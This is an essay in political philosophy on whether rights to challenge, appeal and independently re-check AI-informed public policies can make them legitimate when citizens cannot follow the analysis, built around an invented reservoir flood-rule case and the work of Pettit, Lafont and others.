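# Contestability instead of comprehension as a basis for legitimate AI-informed decisions

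## Decisions that rest on AI analysis citizens cannot follow

Public authorities have begun to base decisions on the output of artificial intelligence systems. Some of these AI-informed decisions settle one person's case, such as a welfare claim or a parole hearing, while others set general policy for a region or a country. In 2020 the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises on agency procedure, published a survey of AI use across 142 federal departments, agencies and subagencies. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, takes the spread of AI use found in that survey as a sign that doubts about rightful authority are already a standing feature of public administration.

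Doubts about the legitimacy of AI-informed decisions arise because the people bound by them often cannot follow how and why the analysis supports them. A government can give up the analysis, or it can look for something other than comprehension to make the decision legitimate. One candidate is contestability, which means that people can challenge a decision with a real prospect of changing it. Could guaranteed ways to challenge a policy, appeal against it and re-check it independently make the policy legitimate, even if hardly anyone understands the analysis? And what institutions would that take?

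### An invented case: the reservoir rule

Suppose a water authority adopts a new rule for releasing water from its reservoirs in a river basin. An AI system designed the rule, and nobody affected can follow how the system derived it, though the rule performed well on past floods. It cuts expected yearly flood damage across the basin from 50 to 40 million euros. In one valley of 4,000 people, it raises expected yearly damage from 1 to 2 million euros.

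For the valley, that means damage rises from 250 to 500 euros per person per year. Elsewhere in the basin, damage falls from 49 million to 38 million euros, so the others gain eleven euros for each euro the valley loses. The residents can easily follow this arithmetic, but they cannot work out why it had to be this rule. Another rule might have reduced damage elsewhere to 40 million and spared the valley. Part of the eleven million gain might also depend on the particular floods in the record and not recur over the next twenty years.

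### Legitimacy and perceived legitimacy

Legitimacy is a decision's rightful claim to bind people, including those who disagree with it. The entry on the subject in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2010) treats it as a virtue of political institutions and of the decisions made within them, and asks whether the concept is primarily descriptive or normative. The descriptive concept refers to perceived legitimacy, which is people's belief that a decision is rightful. Legitimacy and perceived legitimacy can each occur without the other. The water authority might persuade the valley's residents with an attractive brochure and a courteous public meeting, while ignoring everything they said there. It might also hear every objection fairly, answer each one, offer compensation, and still face 4,000 people who think it has robbed them.

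Abiri uses "legitimacy" to mean people's belief that an authority is legitimate. He argues that good performance does not produce this belief by itself. Social media platforms gave far more people the means to speak and organise, yet the public still came to ask why a handful of firms should set the conditions for online speech. Saving ten million euros may likewise fail to persuade people in the valley that the flood rule is legitimate. Abiri also cites a study in China by Fu, Xu and Zhang, which found that legal form alone, without guaranteed rights or independent courts, raised perceived legitimacy even for the censorship of online speech, though voice, neutrality and respectful treatment raised it more. Legal form could presumably do the same for a flood rule. Abiri warns of "legitimacy-washing", in which an institution publishes rules that constrain nobody and holds consultations that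 give nobody a voice. So someone judging whether a channel for objections is adequate cannot simply ask the objectors whether they were satisfied.

### Why people cannot follow the analysis

*How the machine thinks* (Burrell, 2016) separates three forms of opacity. A company or a state may keep a system secret on purpose, people may lack the technical training to read it, and some opacity comes from machine learning itself and the scale at which it works. A statute or a court order can end secrecy, and an expert adviser can make up for a lack of training, but neither does much to reduce the third form.

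Walmsley (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Value of Transparency*, explains where that third form comes from. In older programming, people write the rules, and anyone who can inspect the code can in principle work out the output. In machine learning, people supply the data and the system forms its own rules, which it keeps revising as more data come in. The developers can quickly lose track of how it works.

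He then distinguishes two kinds of transparency. Outward transparency concerns the relation between a system and the people around it. It means being open about the purposes and values behind the system, being honest about what it can and cannot do, and telling people that they are dealing with a machine. This requires little more than honesty, and the water authority could provide it within a week by stating that an AI system designed the rule, that the aim was the lowest total damage, and that the evidence consists of performance on past floods.

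Within functional transparency, which concerns a system's inner workings, Walmsley distinguishes explaining a particular output ("token") from explaining the system in general ("type"). His example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that several US states have used to score the risk that a prisoner will reoffend, based on 137 standard questions. A prisoner may ask why the tool gave him a score of 80%. He may also ask how it weighs answers about housing against answers about education in general. In the basin, a token question would be why the gates opened on a certain night in March, and a type question would be how the rule weighs forecast rain against reservoir levels and the towns downstream.

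The second sort matters more for a general policy, but even a complete answer to it might not give the valley's residents what they want. An AI system can produce a release rule short enough to print on one page, so that any resident can read exactly when the gates will open. Residents would still not know from the page why the design process chose that rule over the alternatives, which is what their complaint is about.

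Walmsley gives two reasons against demanding full functional transparency everywhere. The first is that people may exploit what they learn, as when job applicants put "Oxford" or "Cambridge" into a CV in invisible white text to get past a screening program. That is a minor worry for rivers. The second reason, which he takes from the philosopher Scott Robbins, applies fully. People turn to machine learning because they do not already know which considerations matter, and if they insist on a system whose every step they can explain, they may lose the advantage of using it. If the authority insisted on a rule whose derivation people can follow, the basin could lose some or all of the ten million euros.

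Another fair objection is that human experts are opaque too. Few residents could have followed the reasoning of the hydrologist who drew up the old release schedule. In *Conceptualising Contestability*, Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021) grant that human decisions can be biased and hard to understand, but point out that societies have had a long time to develop safeguards for them, such as written criteria, training, and panels in place of single judges. People are still learning what goes wrong with algorithmic systems. This seems right, but if the difference is one of institutional experience, it could shrink as societies gain more experience with these systems.

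Walmsley tentatively suggests that where functional transparency cannot be achieved, the ability to contest individual outputs, such as one prisoner's score, may be an acceptable substitute.

### How contestability entered AI research

The idea of contestability draws on design research and law. *Designing contestability* (Hirsch, Merced and colleagues, 2017), which grew out of work on an automated tool to assess and train psychotherapists, identified contestability as a new principle for systems that evaluate human behaviour. The therapist both uses the tool and is assessed by it, and so needs a way to correct its errors and record disagreement. According to Lyons and colleagues, the designers proposed testing the model to improve its accuracy; making its output legible, with explanations, confidence scores and a way to trace results; training users; and monitoring the system after release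 for systemic faults. *Shaping Our Tools* (Mulligan, Kluttz and Kohli, 2019) applied the idea to doctors who use software to support clinical decisions, and argued that contestability would keep professionals actively engaged with such systems better than existing laws and professional standards do. In both cases, the person contesting the system is trained and works with it.

Almada (2019), in *Human intervention in automated decision-making*, considered people with no such training. European data protection law gives them a right to human intervention when a machine decides about them, but Almada found two problems with it. It was unclear whether the right covers only decisions with no human involvement or all decisions that automated processing effectively shapes. People might also lack the information they need to use the right, and the human who intervenes might introduce new biases.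 Almada proposed "contestability by design", which makes the means of contesting a decision a requirement at every stage of a system's life, from the first design choices onwards, whereas the usual practice is to add an appeal form at the end. Aler Tubella, Theodorou and colleagues (2020) observed in *Contestable Black Boxes* that AI researchers had still given the right to contest much less attention than explanation.

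In 2019 the Australian government published a draft set of eight ethical principles for AI, including contestability. As far as Lyons and colleagues know, it was the first such framework to make contestability a principle in its own right. The draft received more than 130 written submissions, 116 of which became public. The researchers read all 116 and analysed the 65 that used terms such as "appeal", "redress" or "compensation".

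Some submissions treated contestability as an end in itself, a democratic entitlement to have power reviewed, while others treated it as a means. The Australian Academy of Science and the Australian National University held that it matters to the extent that it contributes to accountability, and the Gradient Institute, a research body, saw it as an opportunity for people to exercise their autonomy. The view of contestability as a means also dominates the wider literature, according to *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* (2025).

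Lyons and colleagues point out a practical consequence of the dispute. If contestability is only a means, a decision maker can replace it with another tool that serves the same end, for instance by publishing an explanation and calling the duty of transparency fulfilled. The water authority could go further and argue that a good technical audit finds more errors than 4,000 laypeople would, so the valley needs no right to object. That argument might be correct on the instrumental view, but it fails if citizens are owed a say over the power that governs them, because even an excellent audit does not give them one.

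### One person's case and a general policy

The submissions did agree on one point, that contestability protects individuals. This agreement calls for some caution, because most submissions came from universities and companies, and the draft principle itself referred to an algorithm that affects "a person" and to that person's chance to challenge it, so the answers may partly echo the question. But the rest of the field has the same focus. The right to contest in the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation applies to solely automated decisions with a legal or similar effect on someone. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) starts from the expectation that most disputes will end in negotiation between the individual and the decision maker. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) notes that few have spelled out what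 it means for an explanation to enable someone to contest a decision. It also limits its own definition to decisions about individuals, with good reason, because the information that justifies using a model on a whole population can be very different from the information one person needs to dispute a result.

A general policy is harder to contest than a decision about one person. Someone who loses a benefit can point to her file and say that the income figure is wrong, and if she wins, the agency corrects only that entry. The valley's residents have no such file because they are harmed by a change in the odds of a flood that may not come for decades, and any amendment that helps them may flood cellars elsewhere. They also cannot count on finding an error, because the authority can truthfully answer that the rule reduces total damage, as intended, and the residents may object to that aim itself.

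Australia's "robo-debt" system, which Lyons and colleagues describe, gives reason to doubt that enough individual challenges would add up to a challenge to the policy. For four years the government ran an automated program that matched welfare payments against tax returns and sent out debt notices. It pressed recipients to prove that they owed nothing, although the law required the government to prove that they did. Recipients could appeal to an administrative tribunal, which overturned debts on grounds that applied to the whole method, but the program kept running. The government did not concede that the program was unlawful, or agree to refund the payments, until a class action was brought. Many recipients had never contested their notices, even though they had a named debt and a working right of appeal, which is more than people in the valley start with.

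A few of the Australian submissions noted the gap. Some proposed class actions, or grounds of challenge that cover group effects and the algorithm's design, and Deakin University suggested that people might need new institutions for collectively contesting the settings in which AI shapes outcomes. The submissions did not say what such institutions would look like.

### The order of the work

Anyone who builds a channel for challenges in the valley, or judges one that the authority offers, first needs to know the standard it must meet. One source for that standard is Philip Pettit's theory of democracy, which gives citizens the power to reject or amend what their representatives have authored. The standard also has to withstand the suspicion that people cannot usefully challenge what they do not understand. A challenge is any formal objection to a decision, its inputs, its aims or the analysis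 behind it. Once the standard is set, the residents need to know on what grounds a challenge can succeed.

Grounds for a challenge are of little use to people who learn of the rule after the flood, so the channel must also give challengers notice, legal rights and expert help. They also need independent re-verification, a check of the analysis by people and tools that do not depend on those who produced it. Without it, the only evidence about the model is the authority's own account. A forum such as a court, tribunal, ombudsman or panel must then hear the case. For the challenge to count as an appeal, which comes after the decision, the forum must have the power to change what the authority decided.

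The next job is to provide a remedy, which the authority needs to plan for when it adopts the rule. If it has already dismantled the old release system, it may have nothing to return to when it loses a challenge. The last job is to test the channel for challenges, for example by putting a rule with a known fault through it. Testing is needed because a record in which no challenger has ever won could mean either that the rules are sound or that the hearings are ineffective.

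## The democratic case for a right to challenge

The political philosopher Philip Pettit works in the republican tradition, which holds that people are free so long as nobody has arbitrary power over them. A government has such power when it can impose laws at will, whatever the people living under them think. Pettit (2025), in *The what, the why and the how of democracy*, takes democracy to be any system that gives citizens an adequate and equal degree of control over government. His test of that control is whether people who dislike a measure have reason to think its passing was just tough luck. They do if the system requires every decision to take into account and balance the rival claims, including theirs.

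The valley residents in the reservoir case could apply this test to the flood rule without knowing any hydrology. The rule raises their flood damage and lowers everyone else's. They may live where the water has to go, in which case any fair procedure would have led to the same result. But it may also be that nobody looked for a rule that would spare them, because 4,000 people are too few to decide an election.

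### Citizens as authors and as editors

In *Depoliticizing Democracy*, Pettit (2004) prefers to see democracy as a way of making public reasons govern policy, rather than taking the familiar view that it lets a people impose its collective will. Public reasons are considerations that everyone in a society accepts as relevant to public decisions, and expects everyone else to accept, even though people weigh them differently. Some concern general prosperity, or how well a policy achieves agreed ends. Others are complaints from one group that the rest recognise as reasonable, such as Pettit's example that a proposal will make life difficult for people in rural areas. Both sides in the basin therefore have a public reason. The authority can cite ten million euros of avoided damage, and the valley's residents can cite the rule's effects on the valley.

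Pettit calls it a false negative when a government overlooks a policy that public reasons support, and a false positive when it adopts one that they do not support. He relies on elections to prevent false negatives, because rival candidates have a motive to search for policies that voters would welcome. Elections do less to prevent false positives and can even produce them. A majority may vote through policies in its own interest, or insiders may secretly use their office, connections or wealth to bend policy to their advantage. Pettit therefore argues for contestation, meaning that people who believe a decision does not serve the common interest must be able to challenge it, with some prospect that the government will amend or drop it. He mostly has factions in mind, but his definition of a false positive covers any misperception of what public reasons support, so an unintended modelling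 error would count too.

Pettit (2002), in *Two-dimensional Democracy and the International Domain*, compares the two roles to those of author and editor. The people write policy collectively through elections and, as individuals and groups, edit their representatives' work by contesting it. He finds the same division in republican Rome, where the consuls led the government but needed the senate's support and had to avoid the veto of the tribunes, who represented the common people.

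Pettit thinks that citizens with working channels of challenge control government in the same three ways that newspaper editors control what their paper prints. Editors have interventional control when they object to a piece and get it changed or dropped. They have inhibitory control when the writer expects an objection and alters the piece beforehand. They have virtual control over every piece they let through, even if they do nothing, because they could have stopped it and the outcome would have been different if their views had been different.

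With an AI-informed policy, inhibitory control has to work on the officials, because the threat of a lawsuit doesn't affect a system that searches for the lowest total damage. An official who expects the valley's residents to object can tell the system to consider only rules that leave no community worse off by more than a fixed amount. Virtual control looks more fragile, since people may let a bad policy through simply because they notice nothing wrong.

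An editor who had to argue over every sentence could never get a newspaper out, so newspapers also issue guidelines and ask writers to consult the editor in advance. Pettit applies the same reasoning to government. Courts, tribunals and ombudsmen help people challenge decisions, while other arrangements make it less likely that a government does anything people would want to challenge. He lists constitutional limits, compulsory consultation before a decision, and the appointment of independent officials, such as auditors and statisticians, to jobs that politicians would be tempted to abuse. In the basin, a statutory cap on the extra damage that any one community must bear would remove much of the valley's complaint and protect residents who would never have gone to a hearing.

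Whoever made a decision must not also hear challenges to it. Otherwise, Pettit argues, the hearing would be unlikely to properly test whether public reasons support the decision, and the challengers would have no confidence in the result. He applies the legal maxim that no one should judge their own cause to politicians who draw electoral boundaries, a job that many countries have given to commissions. The maxim applies equally to a water authority that has bought an AI system, adopted its rule and announced the savings.

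### What a challenge by argument requires

Pettit's 2002 paper names three preconditions for contesting government decisions by argument rather than by force or defiance. A society must have a stock of public reasons, which usually builds up as a by-product of public and parliamentary debate. It must be clear what the government is doing and how it claims to justify it, for instance because the law requires agencies to put their reasons on record. And people in different parts of society must trust the forums that hear challenges to decide them on their merits. Pettit describes the paper's argument as close to that of his chapter *Democracy, Electoral and Contestatory* (2000).

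There is also a more formal requirement. A decision must have a more or less coherent justification in the first place, or an argument has nothing to get hold of. This is Pettit's main case against government by referendum, and he makes it with a small logical example, which can be fitted to the basin. Imagine three voters and three referendums:

| Voter | Past floods are a good guide to future floods | If they are, the basin should adopt the rule | The basin should adopt the rule |
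|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | No | No |
| B | No | Yes | No |
| C | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Every voter is consistent, but the majorities accept both premises and reject the conclusion that follows from them. A downstream town that asks why it cannot have the rule gets no answer, because the electorate has no consistent position. According to Pettit, no procedure that treats all voters and all issues even-handedly can rule out such results for every possible pattern of votes. A legislature or an agency can notice the inconsistency and revise one of its judgments, but a whole electorate is too large and loosely organised to do so, which is why Pettit wants representatives to do most of the authoring.

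An agency that adopts an AI system's output without committing to any reasons for it leaves challengers in much the same position as that downstream town. If the water authority says it trusts the rule because past floods are a good guide to future ones, residents of the valley can dispute that claim. They have no claim about floods to dispute if the authority says only that the system recommended the rule.

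### The argument applied to AI-informed policy

Pettit's subject is government in general, and anyone who wants to extend his theory to policies that rest on an analysis citizens cannot follow has to add something to it. The argument might run like this:

1. A government's power over people is legitimate when they share adequate and equal control over it.
2. Citizens can share such control without devising policies themselves, so long as they can elect representatives and can challenge what the government decides.
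3. To challenge a policy is to argue that public reasons do not support it.
4. People can make that argument about an AI-informed policy without comprehension of the analysis.
5. A forum can tell a sound challenge to the analysis from an unsound one.
6. When a challenge succeeds, the authority can still change the policy.
7. So an AI-informed policy that citizens cannot follow can be legitimate, provided that they have elections and working channels for challenge.

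Premises 2 and 3 come from Pettit. He comes close to premise 1, although the 2025 paper refers to laws that citizens can view as despotic towards none. Someone who thinks that legitimacy depends on good results or on consent would reject premise 1.

He does not supply premise 4, which replaces comprehension with contestability. His demand for transparency is compatible with it, because he asks that people can see how a government claims to justify a decision, which is a weaker requirement than being able to follow how somebody derived the policy. People in the valley can complain about their own losses without access to the model. But a critic could reply that "this rule did best on past floods" is only a result, and that a justification would have to explain why people should believe it. Whether premise 4 is true probably depends on the complaint.

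Pettit also omits premise 5. He requires the forum to be impartial, but an impartial tribunal could not tell whether the projected savings are real if it had nobody to rerun the analysis. He needs premise 6, since a challenge must have some prospect of success, but he has no special reason to argue for it because a parliament can usually repeal a statute. The water authority, however, may have scrapped the old release system it would need to go back to.

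### Lafont's different defence

Cristina Lafont, a philosopher at Northwestern University, defends legal challenges on other grounds. *The Democratic Case for Judicial Review* (Lafont, 2016) concerns the power of courts to strike down unconstitutional laws. Critics often portray this as a few judges overruling the people. Lafont answers that this picture leaves out the citizens who bring the case. They believe that a statute is unconstitutional, and they belong to the people just as much as its supporters do, so the court is settling, for the time being, a disagreement among the people.

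Lafont argues that the debate a case starts matters as much as the ruling. A challenge obliges a policy's supporters to justify it in public, in terms of everyone's rights. In *Juridicocratic Shortcuts to the Long Participatory Road of Democracy?*, Gädeke (2020) explains how Lafont develops this idea in her later book. Lafont argues there that judicial review gives citizens a right that ordinary politics cannot secure, the right to reopen public debate on a contested law and have it focus on whether the law is constitutional.

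Lafont disagrees here with Pettit, who wants committees or tribunals to hear some complaints away from popular discussion because he thinks passion can wreck a policy that works. In the 1988 American presidential campaign, Michael Dukakis lost ground when his opponent drew attention to a horrific crime by a Massachusetts prisoner on furlough, even though the state's crime figures compared favourably with those elsewhere. One bad flood in the valley could likewise wreck the flood rule, because the towns that stayed dry would get no coverage. Lafont worries that a review closed to public debate also excludes all the other citizens, who have an equal right to shape the result. Both dangers seem real, and a forum can reduce them by deciding on the evidence and publishing the challenge, the authority's answer and its own reasons.

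Lafont's account suits general policies well in one respect. She discusses a remark by Jeremy Waldron, a prominent opponent of judicial review, that advocacy groups pick plaintiffs who embody the features they want to stress, and that the litigant's own circumstances have usually been forgotten by the time the US Supreme Court considers the issue. Lafont doesn't see this as a problem, because people who challenge a statute in court are acting as citizens with a political aim. One household in the valley could likewise bring a case about how risks are shared across the whole basin.

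Applying her argument to the valley stretches it, however, because her paper deals with legislation and expressly sets aside administrative decisions, such as those of a water authority. The flood rule may also be unfair without violating anyone's constitutional rights. And it is doubtful that litigation often produces the debate she hopes for. Gädeke points to filter bubbles, fake news and political attacks on judges, and sees a risk that judicial review becomes a shortcut that bypasses the public. Cannilla and Suteu, in *Ciudadanía y justicia*, argue from US Supreme Court case law that judicial review does not work as Lafont assumes.

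### Unelected forums, unequal challengers and the limits of a veto

In a passage quoted in *Democracy and Judicial Review*, Waldron objects that judicial review disenfranchises ordinary citizens by privileging majority voting among a few unelected judges. Richard Bellamy's *Political Constitutionalism* echoes his arguments. Roussin (2013), in *Démocratie contestataire ou contestation de la démocratie ?*, brings a similar charge against Pettit. She grants that contestation belongs to democracy and can improve its decisions. But it would be carried out largely by courts, agencies and expert commissions, and she argues that unless these institutions come under closer democratic control, they can become a way of contesting democracy itself.

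Roussin also thinks that people who value contestation because it improves decisions tend to treat it like a scientific controversy with one right answer, and overlook the conflicts of interest and power behind it. This is a serious danger with AI-informed policy, where experts could close a case about fairness because they found no error in the flood model.

Pettit replies that independent bodies are undemocratic only if democracy means rule by a collective will. If it means rule by public reasons, a tribunal that tests decisions against those reasons serves democracy, and parliament can keep ultimate control at arm's length, as it does over electoral commissions. People who care most about having an equal vote are unlikely to accept that definition, so the reply does not settle much. But the objection is weaker for the flood rule than for statutes, because no legislature wrote the rule.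 An authority adopted what an AI system produced, and the officials a tribunal would overrule may be unelected, like the tribunal's members.

If a parliament had debated the rule and voted for it, Waldron's argument would apply in full. The forum might then send the rule back with reasons and leave the final decision to parliament. Lafont does not object to weaker forms of review and accepts that a country such as Canada, which has one, can be democratically legitimate. Giuffré, in an article forthcoming in *Análisis Filosófico*, goes further and argues that the strong form of review makes rulings hard to revise and so produces the blind deference to others' decisions that Lafont set out to avoid.

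Another objection is that a right everyone holds equally can still serve mainly those with money, education and time. White (2014) looks for institutions that counter the risk of oligarchy, a risk he believes is always present in capitalist societies. The owner of a riverside business park downstream could hire lawyers and hydrologists to fight any amendment, which a tenant in the valley could not afford to do.

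Pettit points to a different inequality, which he takes from the economist Mancur Olson. When a measure helps many people a little and harms a few people a lot, the few have a stronger incentive and a better opportunity to organise. The valley could be such a lobby. If it got the rule withdrawn, towns that had barely noticed their gains would together lose eleven million euros a year.

His theory offers some answers to both problems. Environmental and consumer groups, inspectorates and citizens' assemblies can object on behalf of people who do not, and forestalling measures protect people whether or not anyone objects. For disputes over where to put roads, prisons and airports, he suggests deliberative polls, in which perhaps three hundred randomly chosen people study a question together before giving their opinions. Such a poll would include people from the downstream towns as well as the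 valley. However, campaign groups choose their causes, and they may not take up the case of a valley of 4,000 people.

The objection that a power to block is not a power to propose seems the most troublesome for the valley. The alternative rule that might spare the valley would bring damage across the whole basin to 41 million euros a year, one million more than under the AI system's rule. Adopting it would save the valley one million euros and cost everyone else two million. If a forum could only strike down the AI system's rule, doing so would save the valley the same amount but cost everyone else eleven million, so the forum would have good reason not to use its veto.

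Pettit would call the alternative a false negative, meaning an option that the authority overlooked. He leaves false negatives mainly to elections, where the valley has few votes. But he accepts that the two roles can blur. Editors negotiate with writers until they look like co-authors, and forums that hear challenges can become sources of proposals. Public opinion can have the same effect. Pettit cites the historian Oliver MacDonagh, who found that improvements in factories and on emigrant ships in Victorian Britain came from cycles of publicised abuse, popular outrage and government response, without voters electing reforming politicians.

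But anyone who heard about conditions in a Victorian factory could say roughly what ought to change. The valley's residents can say that they want a rule that spares them, but only someone who can run the AI system can find out whether a good one exists and what burden it would place on others. If the residents could make the authority repeat the search under a constraint they choose, they would have something close to a power to propose rules.

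### Six tests for a set of channels

These arguments and objections suggest what to ask of any real set of channels:

1. The authority states publicly, in terms that all sides accept as relevant, what the policy is for, who gains and who loses, and why it trusts the analysis.
2. Anyone who bears a burden under the policy can start a challenge at a cost they can afford, in person or through a body that acts for them.
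3. The challenge can address the whole policy and its aim, as well as errors in one person's case.
4. The forum is independent of the authority and can have the analysis checked by people who are also independent of it.
5. The forum can get the policy changed and can make the authority search for alternatives.
6. The authority and the forum give their reasons in public, and elected representatives can take the matter up again.

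Suppose the water authority publishes the aim of the flood rule and the damage figures, accepts written objections free of charge for six weeks, and has its chief engineer answer each one on its website. The authority does fairly well on the first test, although it has not explained why the record of past floods should be a good guide to the next twenty years. It passes the second test for residents who hear of the deadline and can write an objection. Residents may object to the aim as well as the figures, so it also passes the third, at least formally.

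It fails the fourth and fifth tests. The chief engineer is judging a rule that his own employer adopted, nobody outside the authority can run the model, and he only has to reply. His replies are public, which meets part of the sixth test, but no elected body has to read them. A resident who asked for a rule that spares the valley might receive an assurance that the authority had considered every option, and would have no way to find out whether the 41-million-euro rule exists.

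## Whether people can challenge what they do not understand

Under Pettit's theory, challengers must argue that public reasons do not support a decision. The theory does not show that people can do this when they cannot follow the analysis behind a policy. They may be unable to, because an argument needs reasons. If the reasons for the flood rule are inside an AI system, a resident of the valley can tell a hearing that she dislikes the rule, but she cannot say what is wrong with it.

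In this simple form the objection is mistaken, because the authority's reasons for adopting the rule are different from the way the system arrived at it. The resident can dispute those reasons without knowing anything about how the system works, for instance by saying that total damage is the wrong aim. But someone with a better version of the objection can accept all this and still argue that she needs to understand more than she does.

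### Publicity, explanation and silence

One version starts from the publicity principle, which requires that the reasons for using public authority be accessible to the people subject to it. A water authority serves ends that a legislature has set, and people need to be able to see how its decisions connect with those ends. Suppose the law tells it to reduce flood damage "with due regard to every community". The authority can show that total damage falls. But if nobody can tell what regard the valley received in the design process, nobody can tell whether the authority has followed the law. The residents have an interest in being treated as equals and also in being able to see that they are.

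Part of this worry concerns individuals. If a parole board refuses to release a prisoner because he resembles people who reoffended, its reason is about other people. This objection is weaker against a general policy, which is based on averages whether a machine or a committee designs it. The demand for accessible reasons applies to both individual decisions and general policies.

Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, reaches a similar demand by asking what makes it permissible for some people to govern others. He thinks it matters what they use their power for, how they use it and whether they have the right to it, and that a good outcome settles only the first of these. Those who govern must therefore be able to explain their decisions well enough for a reasonably competent citizen to determine that they are acting legitimately and with proper authority.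 He imagines a town that appoints 100 litter constables by a secret random draw and keeps no record of it. One of them orders you to pick up some litter. You cannot find out whether she is entitled to, and Lazar concludes that the town has failed to give her any authority over you.

Lazar counts contestability among the conditions of legitimate power, but he thinks it requires publicity, because people cannot hold officials to a standard if they cannot tell whether the officials are meeting it. If he is right, contestability cannot replace every kind of comprehension. He also holds that officials owe explanations mainly to the political community, not only to the people a decision affects. A downstream town that gains from the flood rule could therefore demand to know what the rule does to the valley.

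The version that troubles the proposal most comes from Pettit's own theory. He credits citizens with control over policies they let pass, on the ground that they could have stopped them. Their silence can only count as control if they would have noticed a harmful policy and objected to it. Suppose each flood in the valley costs 20 million euros, and the new rule raises the chance of one from 5% a year to 10%. That gives the rise in expected yearly damage from 1 to 2 million. If each year's risk is independent of the last, the valley's first ten years might go like this:

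| Floods in ten years | Chance under the old rule | Chance under the new rule |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 35% |
| One | 32% | 39% |
| Two or more | 9% | 26% |

A household that sees one flood in a decade has learned almost nothing about whether the rule harmed it, because one flood was nearly as likely before the rule. Even at twice the earlier risk, the valley has about a three in four chance of seeing one flood or none in ten years. Residents could therefore live with the doubled risk for a decade without complaining, and an official would be wrong to take their silence for approval.

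### Showing that a result is wrong

Walmsley's main reply is that people can challenge a decision as erroneous, unjust or unfair without knowing exactly how the system reached it. One example is COMPAS, a tool that scores a prisoner's risk of reoffending, whose owner treats the calculation as a trade secret. Walmsley cites an analysis by Julia Angwin and colleagues that compared the scores with whether people later reoffended. Among those who did not, African Americans were almost twice as likely as white people to have been labelled higher risk. The researchers showed this disparity without seeing the formula.

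Walmsley adds that bias across a group is easier to establish than bias in one decision, because an agency can usually defend a single result with a plausible story. This should encourage people who want to challenge a general policy, but they need many results to reveal a pattern. COMPAS scores every prisoner it assesses, whereas the basin may have one serious flood in several years. The valley's residents would therefore have to rely on flood simulations, which they cannot run themselves.

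Walmsley thinks people can allege unfairness without seeing inside a system, but he concedes that they cannot judge how much accuracy to give up for fairness unless they know, for example, how much a person's race contributes to the score. That requirement seems too strict for the flood rule. An analyst could see the trade-off by running the search again with a cap on the valley's losses and comparing the results. The analyst would need permission to run the system but would not need to understand how it works.

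His concession does hold for complaints about the grounds of a decision. Imagine that the training data included letters of complaint to the authority, and the system learned to send water where few people write letters. That would be objectionable even if the rule saved as much money as predicted. Residents could not discover it from the damage figures, so somebody would have to look at what went into the system.

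### Deference without knowledge

Most citizens will never look for faults in a flood model. They will defer to somebody, and the publicity objection suggests that deferring in ignorance means giving up control. Lafont (2020), in *A militant defence of democracy*, avoids that conclusion by separating three senses in which deference can be blind:

- **Informationally blind:** the person knows nothing about the issue.
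- **Reflectively blind:** the person has no reason at all for deferring to this particular agent.
- **Politically blind:** the person has no reason to expect the agent's decisions to match those she would make herself if she thought the matter through with the relevant information.

A voter who picks a candidate by tossing a coin defers in a politically blind way, because for all she knows the winner will work against everything she cares about. Someone who cannot follow a technical decision, but has reason to think that the people making it share her priorities, is only informationally blind. Lafont holds that informational blindness is compatible with democratic control. The citizen may turn out to be mistaken about the decision-makers' priorities, but Lafont does not consider her politically blind for that reason.

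This helps the case for contestability, since it allows a policy to be legitimate even if hardly anyone follows the science behind it. It also means the water authority can't argue that people should trust the system because of its record. Lafont (2020), in *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts*, discusses citizens who defer to majority votes because they believe majorities are the most likely to be correct. Their deference is not reflectively blind, since they have a reason for it, but she still calls it politically blind because they would accept the result whether or not it fitted their values. Similarly, an excellent record on past floods gives people a reason to expect that the rule will achieve its aim, but no reason to share that aim.

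She also denies that a right to withdraw from an arrangement is enough. She argues that people who let a dictator make every decision would not be living in a democracy merely because they could change their minds later. The same criticism would apply to a channel that let the valley's residents stop the flood rule without ever being told what the rule was for.

Lafont thinks that people can obey a decision blindly but cannot blindly make it their own. The same decision may have several incompatible justifications, each with different implications for what else they should believe. For example, a vote to permit gene editing of human embryos might be right because the technique is harmless or because its benefits outweigh its risks. Residents of the basin likewise need to know why the valley floods more under the rule to know what they are agreeing to. If the terrain means that any good rule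 must send water through the valley, accepting the rule commits them to very little. If the reason is that the authority counts damage in euros and houses there are cheap, they would be accepting a principle that could also decide where the authority builds its next dike.

### Four things a challenger might need to understand

Most of the disagreement so far comes from treating comprehension as a single thing. It has at least four possible objects:

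| Object | The question in the basin |
|---|---|
| The mechanism | How did the system derive this rule? |
| The aims and trade-offs | What did the authority tell it to minimise, and whose losses did it accept in return? |
| The evidence of reliability | Why should a rule that did well on past floods do well on future ones? |
| The effect on oneself | How much more often will my street flood? |

People can usually challenge a decision without knowing how the AI model works. Lazar himself wants to know which rules an agency applied, what data it used, whether it treated like cases alike, and who was responsible for what. He does not ask for detailed technical explanations of AI models. In Australia's robo-debt scandal, he criticizes the program for averaging people's incomes, a flaw that anyone with irregular work can understand.

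Asking how a model works may even leave challengers worse off. Pamuk points out in *Beyond Transparency* that technical explanations of a complex model often come from a simpler model that experts build to imitate it. The experts decide which features to preserve, and most people need another expert to interpret the result. Residents who demanded to know how the system works might receive a contractor's simplification that they have no way to check.

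Unless citizens know a policy's aims and trade-offs, they have no basis for expecting it to match their priorities, so their deference is politically blind. The aims are also the easiest part to explain, because people chose them. Pamuk argues that governments should concentrate on justifying what they told a system to optimise, how well it does so, and how it distributes benefits and burdens across society. She thinks this would let the public judge the system as a whole, even if the relation between its inputs and outputs never made intuitive sense.

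One of her cases is the algorithm that set grades for British school-leavers after the Covid-19 pandemic stopped their A-level exams. It used each school's past results and each student's rank within the school. Almost 40% of students received lower grades than they expected, and good students at large state schools lost the most. The government explained it had wanted to limit grade inflation and keep to past averages. People could connect that aim with the results, and they protested. The head of the exams regulator and the most senior civil servant at the education department resigned.

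The grading algorithm was not a machine-learning system, as Pamuk notes, and the students could compare the grades they received with the ones they had expected. Still, the protesters needed to know only what the algorithm was for and what it had done to whom. Pamuk also uses the case to criticise Lazar's procedural criteria. The algorithm would have met them because the education secretary had authorised it, it followed rules, and it did not discriminate on any legally protected ground. This criticism is a little unfair to Lazar, who also wants agencies to disclose the value judgements in a system's design so that people can object to them. But the case shows why a challenger needs information about a system's aims as well as proof that officials followed the procedure.

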